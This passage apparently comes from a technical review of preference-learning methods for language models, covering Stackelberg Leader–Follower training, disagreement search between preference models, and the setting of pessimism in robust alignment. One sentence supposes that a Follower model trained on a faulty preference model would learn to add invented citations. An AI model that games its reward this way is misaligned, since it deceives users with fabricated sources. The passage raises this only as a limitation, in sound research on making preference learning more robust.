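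### When one player moves first

In the ordinary game, the opponent has access to the policy's probabilities but not to the response it will give. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, by Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), one model, the Leader, answers the prompt, and a second model, the Follower, reads that answer and tries to write a better one. Economists call a game with this order of play a Stackelberg game.

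Randomising no longer helps the Leader, because the Follower replies to the actual answer. Suppose 45% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and C beats A 55% of the time. The two games lead to different policies when there is no KL penalty:

| | A | B | C | guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
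| Nash policy | 50% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Leader | 100% | 0% | 0% | 45% |

The Leader chooses A because its worst defeat is the narrowest. The Nash policy gives C 40% of the time, although C is the favourite of the smallest group. The Leader's policy is more predictable, which Pásztor and colleagues see as an advantage where consistency matters. The Leader's guarantee is lower because its opponent is better informed.

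The Follower is also useful after training. If a user doesn't like A, the Follower outputs C, then B, so the user sees all three responses in three attempts. Repeated sampling from the Nash policy would take about 11 attempts on average, because it rarely gives B.

Pásztor and colleagues tested the method on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The Leader did about as well as an approximate Nash policy, and the Follower consistently beat both RLHF and Nash baselines. The Follower also improved other models' answers without further training. But it starts from a finished draft, so its advantage over models that answer once comes partly from having a second attempt.

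This game does not protect against a faulty preference model. In the example with invented citations, the Follower would learn to add such citations to the Leader's ordinary answer.

### Using the game to find errors

Formenti and colleagues use the same order of play for a different purpose. Their Leader looks for an answer, and their Follower looks for a second one that makes the five preference models disagree about which is better. The Leader favours answers for which such a second answer is hard to find. Developers can then ask people to judge the disputed pairs and retrain the preference models on those judgments.

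The threshold for high disagreement flags 10% of the untrained models' pairs. Training increased the flagged share to 33.7%, and the share of all pairs that were both flagged and wrong rose from 4.4% to 9.6%.

It is less clear whether this saves annotators' time. About 30% of the flagged pairs from the trained models were errors, compared with roughly 44% (4.4% out of 10%) for the untrained models. If generating pairs costs much less than human labelling, developers could find more errors per label by generating many pairs with the untrained models and flagging the most disputed ones. The overall error rate also fell after training, from 34.3% to 19.4%. Formenti and colleagues haven't yet tested whether correcting the errors improves the preference models.

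The Leader's objective never rewarded it for winning, but it still won 54.9% of comparisons with a Nash-trained model and 50.7% with the Leader from Pásztor and colleagues' method, as judged by the language model that supplied the true preferences. Avoiding answers on which preference models disagree may therefore be a reasonable way to improve quality, at least in these small experiments.

### What each method guards against

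The methods take the worst case over different things:

| method | opponents | preference models | prompts and annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| average-case training | one fixed opponent | one model | average |
| ordinary Nash policy | every allowed policy | one model | average |
| pessimism, with restricted opponents | policies that the data cover | every function that fits the data well | average |
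| Robust Nash Alignment | every allowed policy | every function within the radius | average over prompts; different annotator mixtures if the radius includes them |
| risk-sensitive games | current policy, with more weight on its most difficult responses | one model | average, or more weight on the worst prompts or groups |
| Stackelberg learning | a Follower that has read the response | one model | average |
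| search for disagreement | a Follower that looks for disputed pairs | disagreement among five models | average |

Only pessimism and Robust Nash Alignment protect the policy during training from errors in the preference probabilities. For a developer worried about a minority of annotators, neither replaces a method such as GLHF, which takes each user's groups into account.

### The price of caution, and how much to buy

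If the preference model is right, guarding against errors in it cannot raise the best achievable worst-case payoff and may lower it. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes this trade-off for reinforcement learning in general, where pessimism reduces the harm from overestimating some options but adds harm from underestimating others.

Pessimism is more likely to rule out a better answer when there is little data. If a new answer has won 7 of its 10 comparisons with the usual one, a 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 40% to 89%. A pessimistic developer would keep the usual answer and might miss a large improvement. If the new answer has won 70 of 100, the interval is 60% to 78%, and the same developer would switch.

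In principle, the same kind of calculation can set the radius in Robust Nash Alignment. Ahmed and colleagues suggest making it large enough to include every statistically plausible preference function. Eight responses to a prompt form 28 pairs, and if annotators judge each pair 100 times, a standard approximation gives a 95% radius of about 0.2. That requires 2,800 judgements for one prompt, while preference datasets often contain only one per pair. A preference model also learns from other prompts, so the real uncertainty may be smaller than this calculation gives, but the developer then needs another way to estimate it.

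With P3O, developers choose a penalty for changing the preference model instead of choosing a set explicitly. A lower penalty means more pessimism. Risk-sensitive games have a similar setting for how much weight to give bad outcomes. Developers will probably tune these settings by measuring win rates with a judge model. This works only if the judge doesn't share the preference model's errors; otherwise, the tuning will favour too little caution.

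A better test would be to collect new human comparisons of the trained policy's own responses. If people's choices often fall outside the range that the method treats as plausible, the range is too narrow. If their choices almost always match the original preference model, the developer can be less cautious. This test can't show how the model's users will change after release, so the developer still has to judge how much to allow for that.
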